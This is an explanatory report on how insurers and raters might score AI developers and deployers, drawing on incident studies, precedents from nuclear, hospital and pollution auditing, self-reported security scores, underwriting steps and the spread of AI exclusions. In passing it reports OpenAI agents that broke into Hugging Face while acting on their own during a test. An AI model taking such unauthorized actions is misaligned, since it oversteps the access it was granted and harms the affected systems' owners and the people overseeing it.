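Erin Kenneally, who runs a company that supplies insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk, reviewed 357 AI incidents from about a year of public reports ending in March 2026. Her sources included the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such reports. For each incident, she asked whether a standard cybersecurity measure would plausibly have prevented or substantially reduced the harm. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, reports that the answer was no in 329 cases, or 92%. In the other 28, such measures would have helped somewhat but would not have prevented the harm completely.

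The figure concerns only conventional security. Multi-factor login verifies a user's identity and software updates fix known vulnerabilities, but neither checks whether an authorized agent has made a sensible decision. For example, a firewall wouldn't stop a lawyer from filing a brief with an invented citation, but a rule that somebody must look up every citation might. Kenneally's result suggests that a deployer score copied from a cybersecurity questionnaire would miss most of what goes wrong. It doesn't show how many of the 357 incidents better AI controls would have prevented.

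The sample is also limited because incidents reach public databases mainly when journalists, courts or victims make them known. It will probably include a chatbot that insults a celebrity but miss an agent that quietly overpays 450 refunds. It also excludes attacks that ordinary security stopped, which makes ordinary security look less useful than it is. Kenneally's company may benefit if insurers conclude that their existing questions are inadequate.

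The 92% figure also doesn't show whether the developer or the deployer was at fault. A count of incidents by who was at fault would still need a denominator. If deployers caused 80% of incidents, that might only be because there are hundreds of thousands of deployers and a few dozen developers. To learn whether well-run companies have fewer incidents, one would need to know how many systems each company runs and how heavily people use them.

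### Four losses

Individual cases give a better idea of what each kind of score could catch. Here are four well-known ones, with the score most likely to have flagged each in advance:

| Loss | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Air Canada's chatbot | Deployed system | Testers could have compared its answers with the airline's fare rules |
| Defamation claim over Google's AI Overviews | Deployed system | Testers could have checked the summaries for false statements about people and companies |
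| Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement | Developer | A reviewer could have asked where the training data came from |
| Deepfake fraud against Arup | None | The victim wasn't using AI |

The Air Canada case is the easiest to classify. A model score would have been little help, because a model can't be graded on an airline's bereavement fares if it has no information about them. A deployer score might have worked if the rater had asked who was responsible for what the chatbot could promise. CoSAI blamed the failure on this gap in responsibility.

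AI Overviews are the generated summaries that Google shows above its search results. A model score could have given some warning by measuring how often the model makes things up. But the summary also depends on which web pages the search finds and how the software combines them, so a test of the whole product would be more informative. Google both trains the model and runs the product, as OpenAI did with the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. An audit of the whole company could cover both roles in such cases.

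Anthropic's settlement shows the difference between scoring a model and scoring its developer. The dispute was about pirated books that the company had downloaded. Testers could have given the model a perfect safety grade without learning about the downloads, and the company's customers could hardly have found out either. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Anthropic agreed to pay the settlement from its own balance sheet.

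Criminals used a deepfake to trick the engineering firm Arup into sending them money. Arup could have had the best possible score as a deployer and still lost as much, because the AI belonged to the criminals. Better checks on large payments might have stopped the fraud, but those are ordinary financial controls. A score for whoever made the deepfake software might have revealed weak safeguards against misuse, if the maker was a company that someone rates.

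The right test is easy to find after the fact, and a real assessor might have missed any of these problems. Four famous cases are also not a fair sample. If each case counts equally, two of the four favor scoring the deployed system. If the cases are weighted by money, Anthropic's settlement alone would decide the matter in favor of scoring developers, because it is more than a million times the $812.02 that Air Canada had to pay.

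### An experiment that could settle it

A better experiment would test several models in each of several deployments, as Li and colleagues and Gringras did, while varying what deployers control in practice. Two deployments might differ only in the refund limit, and another two only in whether a person approves large payments. Others could have better monitoring, or a design like CaMeL. The tasks would include ordinary requests as well as attacks, and the researchers would record how often the system failed and how much money it lost or data it leaked each time.

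Testing five models in six deployments on 1,000 tasks would take 30,000 runs, about half the number of answers that Gringras analyzed, though each run would take longer and cost more. The researchers would need to choose the models and deployments as carefully as they make the measurements, because including a model that hardly any company uses, or a deployment with no controls, could push the result in either direction. They should probably choose models and deployments that companies actually use.

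If a large share of the risk came from the model, that would support putting most of the effort into scoring models. If the risk depended mostly on the combination of model and deployer, neither a model's grade nor a list of the deployer's controls would be enough, and somebody would have to test each combination.

If deployment accounted for a large share of the risk, the result would be harder to interpret. It would support assessing deployments as well as models, but it wouldn't show whether to score the whole company or each system. To find that out, researchers would have to visit a number of companies, test several agents at each, and see whether agents from the same company are similarly safe. If a retailer's thirtieth agent turned out to be about as safe as its first, one score for the company could replace many separate assessments.

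## Whether scores of organizations predict harm and stay honest

Nobody has yet tested whether the agents at one company are similarly safe, and no AI deployer score is old enough to have a track record. But people have scored organizations in other fields for decades. Researchers rate companies' computer security, accreditors inspect hospitals, and nuclear operators grade one another's plants. An AI deployer score would have to predict harm at least roughly and be hard for companies to inflate. Scores in other fields have a mixed record on both.

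### Forecasting breaches from outside

The best result on prediction comes from computer security. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (2015), Liu, Sarabi and colleagues tried to forecast which organizations would have a security incident, using only what they could measure from outside.

The team took 258 measurements of each organization's network. Five measured neglect, such as websites with certificates that browsers don't trust, or mail servers that let strangers send spam. Nearly all the others came from daily blacklists of internet addresses that were sending spam, hosting phishing pages or scanning other networks. The team counted how many of an organization's addresses were on the lists, how long each bad period lasted, and how often bad periods recurred.

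They then gathered more than 1,000 publicly reported incidents from August 2013 to December 2014. They trained a statistical model on roughly the earlier half and tested whether it could forecast the later half. The model flagged 90% of the organizations that went on to have an incident and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. On the largest collection of incidents, it did about as well up to a year ahead as a month ahead.

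When the team tried each group of measurements alone, the summaries of these bad spells predicted incidents best. Liu and colleagues suggest that an organization's people and processes change more slowly than the threats it faces. This somewhat supports the premise that a company's habits carry over from one system to the next. But most of the incidents were breaches of web pages, and the most informative sign of neglect was a bad website certificate, so the model may partly have been predicting trouble at a website from signs that the same website was badly run.

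The 90% figure also sounds better than it is, because incidents are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 companies will have a breach next year. The model would flag 90 of them, along with 990 companies that won't have one. Only about 8% of the flagged companies would have a breach, compared with 0.1% of the rest. An insurer could do a lot with that difference. A regulator that fined every flagged company would be wrong eleven times out of twelve. (In the team's data, reported victims were far fewer than 1% of organizations, which makes the problem worse.)

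A small difference in score can also decide whether a model flags a company. With an example cutoff of 0.85, the model would have predicted four of the five biggest breaches of 2014. Home Depot scored 0.85, right at the cutoff, while Target scored 0.84 and would have been missed. Attackers had reached Target through a contractor, and the model used measurements of only Target's own network.

Anyone rating AI deployers would face some of the same difficulties. Organizations often keep incidents quiet, so some of those counted as safe in the data had probably been victims too. It was also hard to tell which organization a network belonged to. The website of Mansfield, Ohio ran on servers owned by the hosting company Linode, so the team had to treat Linode's whole network as the victim. The same problem would arise with a retailer's refund agent, which also runs on another company's machines.

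The forecast doesn't show which controls prevent breaches or how much a breach costs. A company could replace its bad certificates in an afternoon and look safer without being any better at stopping an attack. If insurers used these measurements to set premiums, some companies would do that, and the measurements might then predict breaches less accurately than they did in 2014.

### Accredited hospitals

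American hospitals can choose inspection by a private accreditor, most often the Joint Commission, or by a state agency. In a 2018 *BMJ* study, Lam, Jha and colleagues compared 3,337 privately accredited hospitals with 1,063 reviewed by state agencies. They followed more than 4.2 million patients aged 65 or older admitted for 15 common medical conditions or six common kinds of surgery, and adjusted the results for differences in the patients' risk.

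Hospital accreditation made little difference to patient outcomes. Commins (2018), in *Patient Outcomes No Better For Joint Commission–Accredited Hospitals Than Peers*, describes a study that found no link between accreditation and lower mortality. Accredited hospitals had slightly fewer readmissions within 30 days for the 15 medical conditions studied. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better than those accredited by a lesser-known organization.

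The study was observational, so differences between the hospitals could have biased its results, but the most obvious bias would have favored accreditation. Jha told the press that big, wealthy hospitals are more likely to have the Joint Commission's accreditation and that people expect them to have better outcomes. "We've put a lot of faith and resources into accreditation," he said, according to Advisory Board (2018), a health care research firm.

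Pellegrini (2019) defended accreditation in a column for the American College of Surgeons, citing 170 published articles with a statistical analysis. Of these, 135 (79%) had results that favored accreditation or certification, and only four had negative results. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a count gives a small study the same weight as one with four million patients, and researchers may be more likely to publish positive results. Pellegrini's better argument is that accreditation can't improve every aspect of quality, so studies should measure the outcomes it was designed to improve. Similarly, an AI rater who mostly checked for leaks of customer data shouldn't expect the score to predict mistaken refunds.

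In the *BMJ* study, private accreditation predicted very little about how patients would fare, which isn't surprising when three quarters of hospitals have it. The study doesn't show that inspecting hospitals is useless, because every hospital in it was inspected in some way. An AI certificate could end up predicting just as little if most vendors got one and buyers couldn't tell a narrow pass from an excellent result.

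### Grades for nuclear operators

The closest precedent for a deployer score is probably the work of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which grades the companies that run American nuclear plants. The industry founded it in December 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Ellis, who used to run INPO, writes in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (2015) that its 26 members were all the nuclear utilities in the country.

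Around 2010, INPO inspected each of 66 sites every two years. A team of about 20 people studied the plant's data for two weeks, then spent two weeks on site. Roughly a third of the team were permanent inspectors, and the rest were on loan from the industry. Those who joined for a single inspection could not come from the utility under review. The team looked at figures such as workers' radiation exposure, watched the operators during simulator exercises, and examined how the plant dealt with problems.

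Each site got a grade from 1 (best) to 5. About 40% got a 1, 40–50% got a 2, and 10–15% got a 3 or 4. A 5 would lead to a shutdown, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. Once a year, INPO's president told the 26 chief executives every site's grade in a private meeting, and any executive whose site got a 4 had to explain it there.

Sites with top grades also paid lower premiums to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an industry mutual that could look at the grades but not take copies. Captive International (2019) reports that NEIL covers essentially all the property of American nuclear utilities. According to AM Best, which rates insurers' finances, NEIL also has its own panel of nuclear engineers to help members prevent losses, so it doesn't rely on INPO alone.

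Nuclear plants did become safer. They had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns, and the industry's rate of radiation accidents fell to about a sixth of its 1980s level. But it's hard to know how much of this INPO caused. Every utility belonged to INPO, so there was no group of plants without grades to compare, and a federal regulator also inspected the plants.

It is even harder to find out whether the grades predict anything. INPO keeps them confidential, so outsiders can't check whether plants with a 3 later have more trouble than plants with a 1. The insurance discounts show that NEIL trusts the grades, but serious accidents are too rare to confirm that the grades predict them.

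Research on safety culture, meaning an organization's shared beliefs and attitudes about safety, offers some indirect evidence. Miller, Hammond and colleagues (2019) write that an organization's safety record improves as its safety culture does, and they suggest that evaluations of culture could give early warning of problems. Among other studies, they cite *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, a 2014 study of American nuclear plants by Morrow, Koves and Barnes, who worked for the federal regulator and INPO. But INPO's inspectors look at more than culture, and a good safety record may also make it easier for a plant to have a good culture.

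Ellis doubts that other industries can easily copy INPO. The utilities shared one crisis, and they were regional companies that competed little, used nearly identical technology and had few secrets to protect from each other. AI deployers also share technology, since so many products run on the same few models. But there are hundreds of thousands of deployers, many compete directly, and they may not want a rival's engineer reading their prompts and logs.

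INPO is also expensive. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, or $1.5 million per site. A large bank could afford something like that for its AI systems, but a lamp shop couldn't.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

None of these scores would be much use if the scorers had a reason to lie. The strongest evidence on this comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, an industrial state in India.

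Certain plants there must hire an auditor to measure their pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could lose it for a false report, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants agreed that the reports were unreliable. A plant paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than it would usually cost to collect and analyze the samples, so some auditors were probably not taking all of them.

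Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. They took 473 plants and changed the rules for a randomly chosen half:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to do the work and make a small profit.
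- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

To measure honesty under the old rules, the researchers also sent engineers to some of the other plants. At those plants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a pollutant within the legal limit. The problem was especially clear for particles in the air, where auditors put only 7% of the readings over the limit and the engineers put 59% over it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would show a plant in compliance without looking suspiciously good.

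Under the new rules, false passes fell by about 80%. The plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants reduced it most.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year, and they reported more truthfully under the new ones. So the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one mattered. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. If nobody repeats the readings, a plant can still bribe a well-paid auditor. If plants choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still brings in business, even with some rechecking.

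The regulator had also cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment, so plants had a reason to clean up once they expected the regulator to get accurate reports. An honest AI score might change much less if no buyer, insurer or regulator acted on it.

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries or countries. Rechecking would be harder for AI. An engineer can take a second air sample ten days later, but the refund agent may have a new prompt by then. The vendor would have to keep a copy of the version the auditor tested. Rechecks would also have to allow for honest disagreement, which was common between the two assessors in Huang and colleagues' trial.

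### The Pentagon's contractor score

Many organizations report their own score instead of hiring an auditor. The US Department of Defense has used self-reported scores for contractors' computer security. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses some for each required control it lacks, with larger deductions for more important controls. The lowest possible score is −203.

In January 2021, the defense contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104. In July 2022, an outside consultant told the company that its score was −142. The company's own report implied that it had lost six of the 313 points, but it had lost 252. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2025), the company had not implemented 78% of the required measures.

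*Defense Contractor MORSECORP, Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Massachusetts, lists these scores among the facts the company admitted. MORSECORP didn't correct its score until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena. For almost two and a half years, the Pentagon's records therefore showed a contractor with nearly perfect security. The March 2025 settlement resolved allegations under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. A whistleblower who had sued on the government's behalf received $851,000 of the $4.6 million.

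*For Better or MORSE* (Kanu, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2025) calls it the first settlement under that law over a contractor's failure to promptly update its own score. The precedent is important for AI because a score can become wrong without anybody lying. If a retailer truthfully reports that a person approves every refund above $50 and then raises the threshold to $5,000, the report is false until somebody updates it.

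It's hard to say how common false scores are. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ’s Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025) counts this as the ninth settlement under an enforcement program the Justice Department announced in 2021. Nine cases could mean that most contractors are honest, or that investigators rarely catch the dishonest ones. Random checks would give a better estimate and would also catch some false scores without a whistleblower, although slowly. If inspectors rescored a random 20% of contractors every year, a false score would have a 36% chance of being caught within two years.

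Foley & Lardner also point out that the settlement doesn't indicate any breach. So the case is evidence about whether scores stay honest, but not about whether they predict harm. The score could still be meaningful, since a company with terrible security can avoid a breach for a few years by luck.

### A login control that covered only the firewall

Insurers often rely on applicants' own statements too. In 2022, International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, applied to Travelers for cyber insurance. In the application, which its chief executive and the person responsible for its security both signed, the company said it used multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password, for administrators and other privileged users.

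The policy began in April, and a ransomware attack hit the company in May. According to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022), Travelers said it then found that the company had used multifactor authentication only for its firewall, not for its servers. Travelers said it would not have sold the policy if it had known, and in July it asked a court to cancel it.

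Travelers had good reason to ask about logins, because hackers had broken into the applicant's systems in December 2020 with an administrator's username and password. The applicant told Travelers about that attack and said it had since improved its security. Travelers apparently accepted the form without testing any logins.

Insurance Journal (2022) reported that the two sides agreed in August to void the policy from its first day, so Travelers owed nothing for the attack. The policy was for $1 million, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2022). Because the two sides agreed, no judge had to decide whether the company had misrepresented anything.

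In an earlier dispute, according to Inside Privacy, the insurer Columbia tried to void a policy after a breach at Cottage Health, a hospital operator. Columbia said Cottage Health had misstated facts in its "Risk Control Self Assessment". The policy also excluded losses caused by a failure to "continuously implement" the controls in the application. Under terms like these, a company could answer truthfully and still lose its coverage if its controls later lapsed.

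AI questionnaires would have the same problem. A retailer might answer yes to "Does a person approve the agent's payments?" when a person approves only the largest ones, or when the person approving all of them has 400 to review in a morning. An underwriter would learn more by asking for the approval threshold and a sample of the logs, or by sending the agent a test refund request.

### Who chooses the AI auditor

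Many AI companies still test themselves. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, said, "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". A Fortune commentary (August 2026) argues that there is no independent way to tell a frontier developer with excellent safety practices from one with mediocre practices, because the public sees only what the companies disclose. This is slightly too strong, since groups like SaferAI rate developers from outside, though they too depend on what the companies publish.

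Gillian Hadfield, Dean Ball and other supporters of licensed private verifiers like those in the FRONTIER Act argue that such verifiers understand the technology better than government agencies do, and that competition will keep their standards high and current.

The Gujarat experiment instead supports the AI Frontiers essay's objection to letting developers choose and pay their verifiers (the Institute for Law and AI also published the essay). Gujarat's auditors competed too, and competition pushed their prices too low to pay for the measurements. They also had government licenses that they could lose for false reports, yet nobody trusted the system. Licensing might work better if regulators often repeated the verifiers' tests and withdrew licenses from careless verifiers, but the experiment suggests also changing who picks the verifier.

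Certification of AI agents already has a version of this problem. As *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* explains, the vendor chooses its own auditor. Audit firms want repeat business, and some in the older market for security reports have promised to be "fast and easy". AIUC runs the technical tests itself, which limits a lenient auditor's influence.

But AIUC has a conflict of interest too, since it sells insurance for the agents it certifies. The closest precedent may be credit ratings, where companies pay the agencies that rate their debt. That arrangement contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that selling insurance gives them a reason to certify strictly, because AIUC would bear losses on the agents it certified.

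This is a good reply, and credit rating agencies couldn't have made it. The AI Frontiers essay recommends mandatory liability insurance for AI developers for a similar reason: insurers would risk their own capital on their judgments. But this incentive weakens as the insurer's share of the loss gets smaller.

Suppose an insurer earns $30,000 a year from certifying and covering an agent, with a policy limit of $1 million. (These numbers are invented.) The agent has weak controls and a 1% chance each year of causing $20 million in damage. The insurer expects to pay $10,000 a year in claims, so it profits from accepting the agent, even though the expected damage is $200,000 a year. It would have a reason to reject the agent only if the yearly chance of that damage were above 3%.

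The insurer's share of a loss can shrink further if it can cancel the policy afterward, as Travelers did. Such an insurer can check applicants loosely, collect their premiums, and investigate only those who file a claim. The fees also arrive immediately, while claims may take years, which matters to a young company that wants to grow.

Nuclear insurance has a stronger version of the same incentive. If losses are high, NEIL can charge each member up to ten times its annual premium, although AM Best notes that NEIL has never done so. Each utility therefore has a financial reason to want other members' plants to run well. A mutual insurer for AI deployers could copy this, but a retailer might not want to share the losses of a competitor it can't inspect.

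### What an AI deployer score would need

Liu and colleagues could test their forecasts because they had a list of incidents from other sources. An AI rater would need a similar list, and a long one. Suppose that 2% of well-scored deployers and 4% of badly scored ones have a serious incident each year. A study would need about 1,140 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. It could use far fewer if it counted near misses. If 20% of the well-scored companies and 40% of the badly scored ones had a near miss, about 80 companies in each group would be enough. Nuclear operators track unplanned shutdowns for much the same reason, since meltdowns are too rare to measure safety by.

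Raters also need measurements that don't depend on the company's own account. To test a refund agent's payment limit, which an internet scan can't reveal, a rater could pose as a customer, ask for refunds that the shop's policy forbids, and count how many are granted. It could then report the failures and check a month later whether the shop had fixed them. The second check may be more useful, given how well persistent problems predicted breaches. This method would work for agents that talk to the public, but testing a bank's internal agents would require an assessor with access.

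Audited companies can still pay for the audits, as long as they can't shop around for an auditor. Utilities fund INPO through their dues, but it has no rival they could join instead, and NEIL requires them to belong or show equivalent oversight. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry funds it, and has said that some inspections weren't rigorous enough. AI deployers could pay into a common fund that assigned auditors at random and rechecked a share of their work. Their fees would probably be higher, since the audits in the Gujarat experiment cost nearly twice the market price.

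If a company's score falls whenever it reports a near miss, it will report fewer of them, even if its auditor is assigned. INPO makes it easier for operators to be candid by keeping grades private and removing the plant's name before it shares a lesson with other operators. An AI scheme on the same model could serve insurers and regulators well, but a shop choosing between two refund agents would have no score to look at.

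## Whether insurers can price and enforce good deployment

An insurer could use a deployer score to push companies to run their AI well, by charging those with bad scores higher premiums every year or refusing to cover them. This works only if the insurer can find out how a company runs its AI. Most insurers now know very little about that, and many are preparing to exclude AI losses instead.

### From application to claim

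Underwriting is the process by which an insurer decides whether to cover a risk, on what conditions and at what price. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, describe how it could work for AI agents. AIUC led the report, and its contributors include people at insurers, brokers, OpenAI and Anthropic. For the retailer's refund agent, the steps would be roughly these:

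1. The retailer fills in an application. Browne Jacobson's *When AI goes off-script*, a law firm's advice to insurers, suggests asking what keeps agents out of systems they don't need, what a written policy forbids them to do, and how the company finds AI tools that employees use without permission.
2. The insurer checks the answers by reading audit reports and testing the agent with difficult requests and simulated attacks.
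3. It sets conditions, such as a cap on refunds and a log of every payment.
4. It sets a price. It estimates the expected loss from the test results and the amount of use, adjusts for the agent's tools, its safeguards and the industry, and adds a charge for losses that could hit many customers at once.
5. It keeps testing during the policy. Trout and colleagues expect a lot of manual work at first, and later a flow of data from cloud hosts and model developers.
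6. After a loss, investigators use the logs to establish what happened, and the insurer pays or refuses the claim.
7. The insurer revises its questions. If most claims come from agents without a refund cap, next year's application asks about caps.

Most of this is still a proposal. Its advantage over a certificate is that the insurer would learn from claims which questions were worth asking.

The two firms from the earlier example run refund agents on the same model, but Firm A expects to lose $6,000 a year and Firm B, with worse controls, $180,000. Suppose an insurer adds half of the expected loss to cover its own costs and profit. If it can tell the firms apart, it charges Firm A $9,000 a year and Firm B $270,000, so Firm B could save $261,000 a year in premiums by copying Firm A's controls.

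If the insurer can't tell the two firms apart, it has to charge them the same price, $139,500 each. That isn't worth paying for Firm A, which would avoid only $6,000 in losses, so it leaves. The insurer then has only Firm B and has to raise the price to $270,000. Economists call this adverse selection: the riskiest customers are the most eager to buy, and the insurer can't identify them.

Moral hazard is a change in a firm's behavior after it buys insurance. Firm A's checks prevent $24,000 in losses a year. If they cost $20,000 a year, they are worth having while Firm A pays for its own mistakes. If a policy pays for every mistake and the premium doesn't depend on the checks, Firm A saves $20,000 by dropping them, and the insurer's expected payments rise from $6,000 to $30,000.

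The usual remedy is a deductible, where the customer pays the first part of each loss. Firm A loses an average of only $60 on each missed error, so even a small deductible would leave most of these losses with the firm. Companies mainly want insurance for bigger losses. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) surveyed 600 people involved in buying corporate insurance in six countries and found that frequent minor failures didn't necessarily make a company want more coverage.

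Past severe failures and frequent use of generative AI were both associated with greater demand for insurance. Jia and colleagues interpret this as a possible sign of adverse selection. The sign is fairly weak, because a company that uses AI every day has more to insure, and an insurer can ask how often a company uses it. The pattern would be a problem only if insurers couldn't learn about the past failures or the heavy use.

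### Nine criteria for an insurable risk

Jia and colleagues wrote their report for the Geneva Association, whose members are the chief executives of insurance companies. It applies a test that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published in 1982. The test has nine criteria:

| Criterion | Difficulty with generative AI |
|---|---|
| Losses occur at random | Hard to judge if nobody has systematically checked the system |
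| The largest possible loss is manageable | Faulty AI-written code could disrupt many services |
| The average loss is moderate | Fines and misinformation can be expensive |
| Losses are frequent enough to study | Little data yet, though enough should accumulate in the medium term |
| Insurer and customer know similar things | Insurers struggle to verify how customers manage AI |
| Premiums are adequate and affordable | Uncertainty raises prices, which hurts small companies |
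| Coverage limits are acceptable | Insurers may offer less than customers need |
| Coverage fits public policy | Some AI content is harmful or biased |
| Coverage is legal | Copyright and liability law is still changing |

The Geneva Association (2026) identifies three of these as the worst problems: the largest possible loss, the average loss and the gap in information. The CSIS paper on insurers' retreat from AI names loss frequency instead of average loss in one passage, but the Association's own summary lists average loss. Jia and colleagues call the assessment inherently subjective and offer it as a basis for discussion.

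The average loss may be less of an obstacle than the range of AI losses suggests. CSIS reports losses from 812 Canadian dollars (roughly US$600) for Air Canada to US$1.5 billion for Anthropic, but the first was a customer's claim over bad advice and the second was a copyright settlement, and insurers don't have to pool them. An insurer covering refund agents needs the average loss for refund agents, which a payment cap can keep low. The largest possible loss depends more on how many customers share a model, so a score for one deployer can't do much to limit it.

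A deployer score could help insurers most by narrowing the gap in information. The retailer knows which model its agent runs on, what its prompt contains, and whether the person approving refunds reads the requests, but the insurer usually doesn't. In mid-2025 the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriters at the Lloyd's of London insurance market, surveyed 144 market participants. It reported that "insurers are remote to insureds' use of AI", that they collect little data on it during underwriting, and that most of the answers were opinions. Even so, 86% of underwriters expected their customers to use more AI over the next two to three years.

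Trout and colleagues are also worried by a survey finding that nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters think their customers manage AI risk adequately. In a survey by the consulting firm Deloitte, only one business in five said it had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The comparison suggests that underwriters may be too optimistic, but "adequate" is a lower standard than "mature", and Deloitte asked only about agents. An underwriter could reasonably think that a business with one simple chatbot manages it adequately.

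A company's use of AI is also harder to observe from outside than its computer security. In Jia and colleagues' report, Tomo Asaka of the insurer Tokio Marine notes that an insurer can evaluate many cyber risks from public data, whereas AI mostly sits inside companies. The blacklists and bad certificates that helped forecast breaches have no obvious equivalent for a bank's internal agent. Jia and colleagues suggest that insurers require audits, outside certification, incident reports or restrictions on use as a condition of the policy.

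### From silent coverage to exclusion

Most AI losses today would fall under ordinary policies that neither mention nor price them, which insurers call silent coverage. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that silent coverage accounted for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents as of March 2026. Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that some people in the industry think such warnings are overstated, and that AIUC would benefit if companies bought specialist coverage. The estimate is plausible, though, because insurers wrote most of their standard policies before anyone used AI agents.

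A company with silent coverage may not know whether its policy covers an AI incident. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Insurance Business' *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* explained that most cyber policies require an incident to involve an unauthorized person, or malicious code that a person deployed. An agent acting on its own during a test doesn't clearly fit either description.

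Insurers are now ending some of this silence by excluding AI. Verisk, a company that writes standard policy language for American insurers, released three optional exclusions dated January 2026. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, lists what each removes when the harm arises out of generative AI:

- CG 40 47 removes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (a category that includes defamation) from general liability policies.
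- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury from those policies.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from policies for products and completed work.

Big I, a trade association of insurance agents, reports in *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* that Verisk defines generative AI as a machine-based system that learns from data and can create content or responses. The refund agent would count, since it writes to customers. The exclusions wouldn't affect coverage for a mistaken refund, because a general liability policy wouldn't normally pay for one anyway. But if the agent told a customer how to rewire a broken lamp and the lamp started a fire, the first exclusion could leave the retailer without coverage.

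Some insurers have gone further. W.R. Berkley's exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS objects that a retailer could lose its coverage just because an injured customer's lawyer mentions AI in the complaint. Verisk confirmed in July 2026 that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

American insurers generally need state approval to exclude AI losses from their policies. According to CSIS, The Information reported in April 2026 that state regulators had approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests to do so, and that more than 60 insurance groups had filed for exclusions. But insurers may never use an approved exclusion. AIG has said it has no current plans to apply its own, and *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot* (Phillips, November 2026) reported that not all of those groups had put their exclusions into effect. Before Verisk's forms came out,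 a founder of Testudo, which sells AI insurance, predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt them immediately, which now looks much too high.

The filings may also miss some of the reductions in coverage. The law firm Fenwick tells companies renewing policies in 2026 to check definitions, application questions and revised standard forms for narrower coverage, as well as anything labeled an AI exclusion.

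CSIS also measures the gap with a chart of 14 kinds of AI loss against eight kinds of insurance, which Jia and colleagues adapted from the broker Aon. About 80% of the 112 combinations are excluded unless the customer buys an extension. That figure exaggerates the problem, because a company needs only one of its policies to cover each loss. For example, the chart counts patent infringement as excluded from employment insurance, but a company wouldn't expect that policy to cover it.

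The insurance broker Marsh has asked insurers to hold back on broad AI exclusions. In October, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reported that Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, described "very limited claim activity to date". In a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher, one in five insurance professionals said their customers had already had losses linked to AI. Both could be true, since an insurer with thousands of customers could answer yes after only one such loss.

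Under a blanket exclusion, a deployer can't keep its coverage by improving its controls. Firm A and Firm B would lose the same coverage, and neither could get it back by adding a payment cap. Both would have more reason to avoid losses, since they would have to pay for them, but the only way to satisfy the insurer would be to stop using AI. They also couldn't expect to recover much from the developer. CSIS notes that OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, except for intellectual property claims.

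### Insurers that do cover AI

A small specialty market offers the coverage that standard policies may lose. The main examples differ a lot in what they insure and how closely they look at the customer:

- Munich Re has sold aiSure since 2018. The insurer and the customer agree on a level of performance, such as a maximum error rate, and the policy pays if the AI does worse. The customer can claim its own financial losses without anyone suing it. Experts examine the AI first, and the price depends on the model's error rate.
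- Armilla sells policies of up to $25 million, with backing from insurers at Lloyd's. They cover legal costs and damages when AI underperforms, makes things up or breaks regulations.
- Testudo, which launched its product in January 2026, covers medium-sized and large companies that use generative AI. Its policy responds to legal claims that people make during the policy period.
- CFC added explicit AI coverage to seven of its existing products in June 2026.
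- Beazley's underwriters ask a structured set of questions about AI governance as a condition of coverage.
- AIUC offers up to $50 million and requires a certificate for the agent.

Of these, Beazley's questions seem closest to a deployer score. Munich Re and AIUC examine particular systems. Testudo's chief executive told Ross (2026) that the company can quote a price within an hour from "high-level factors" about the model's supplier, how the customer uses the model, and the customer's business. An hour is not enough time to check a retailer's refund approvals, for example.

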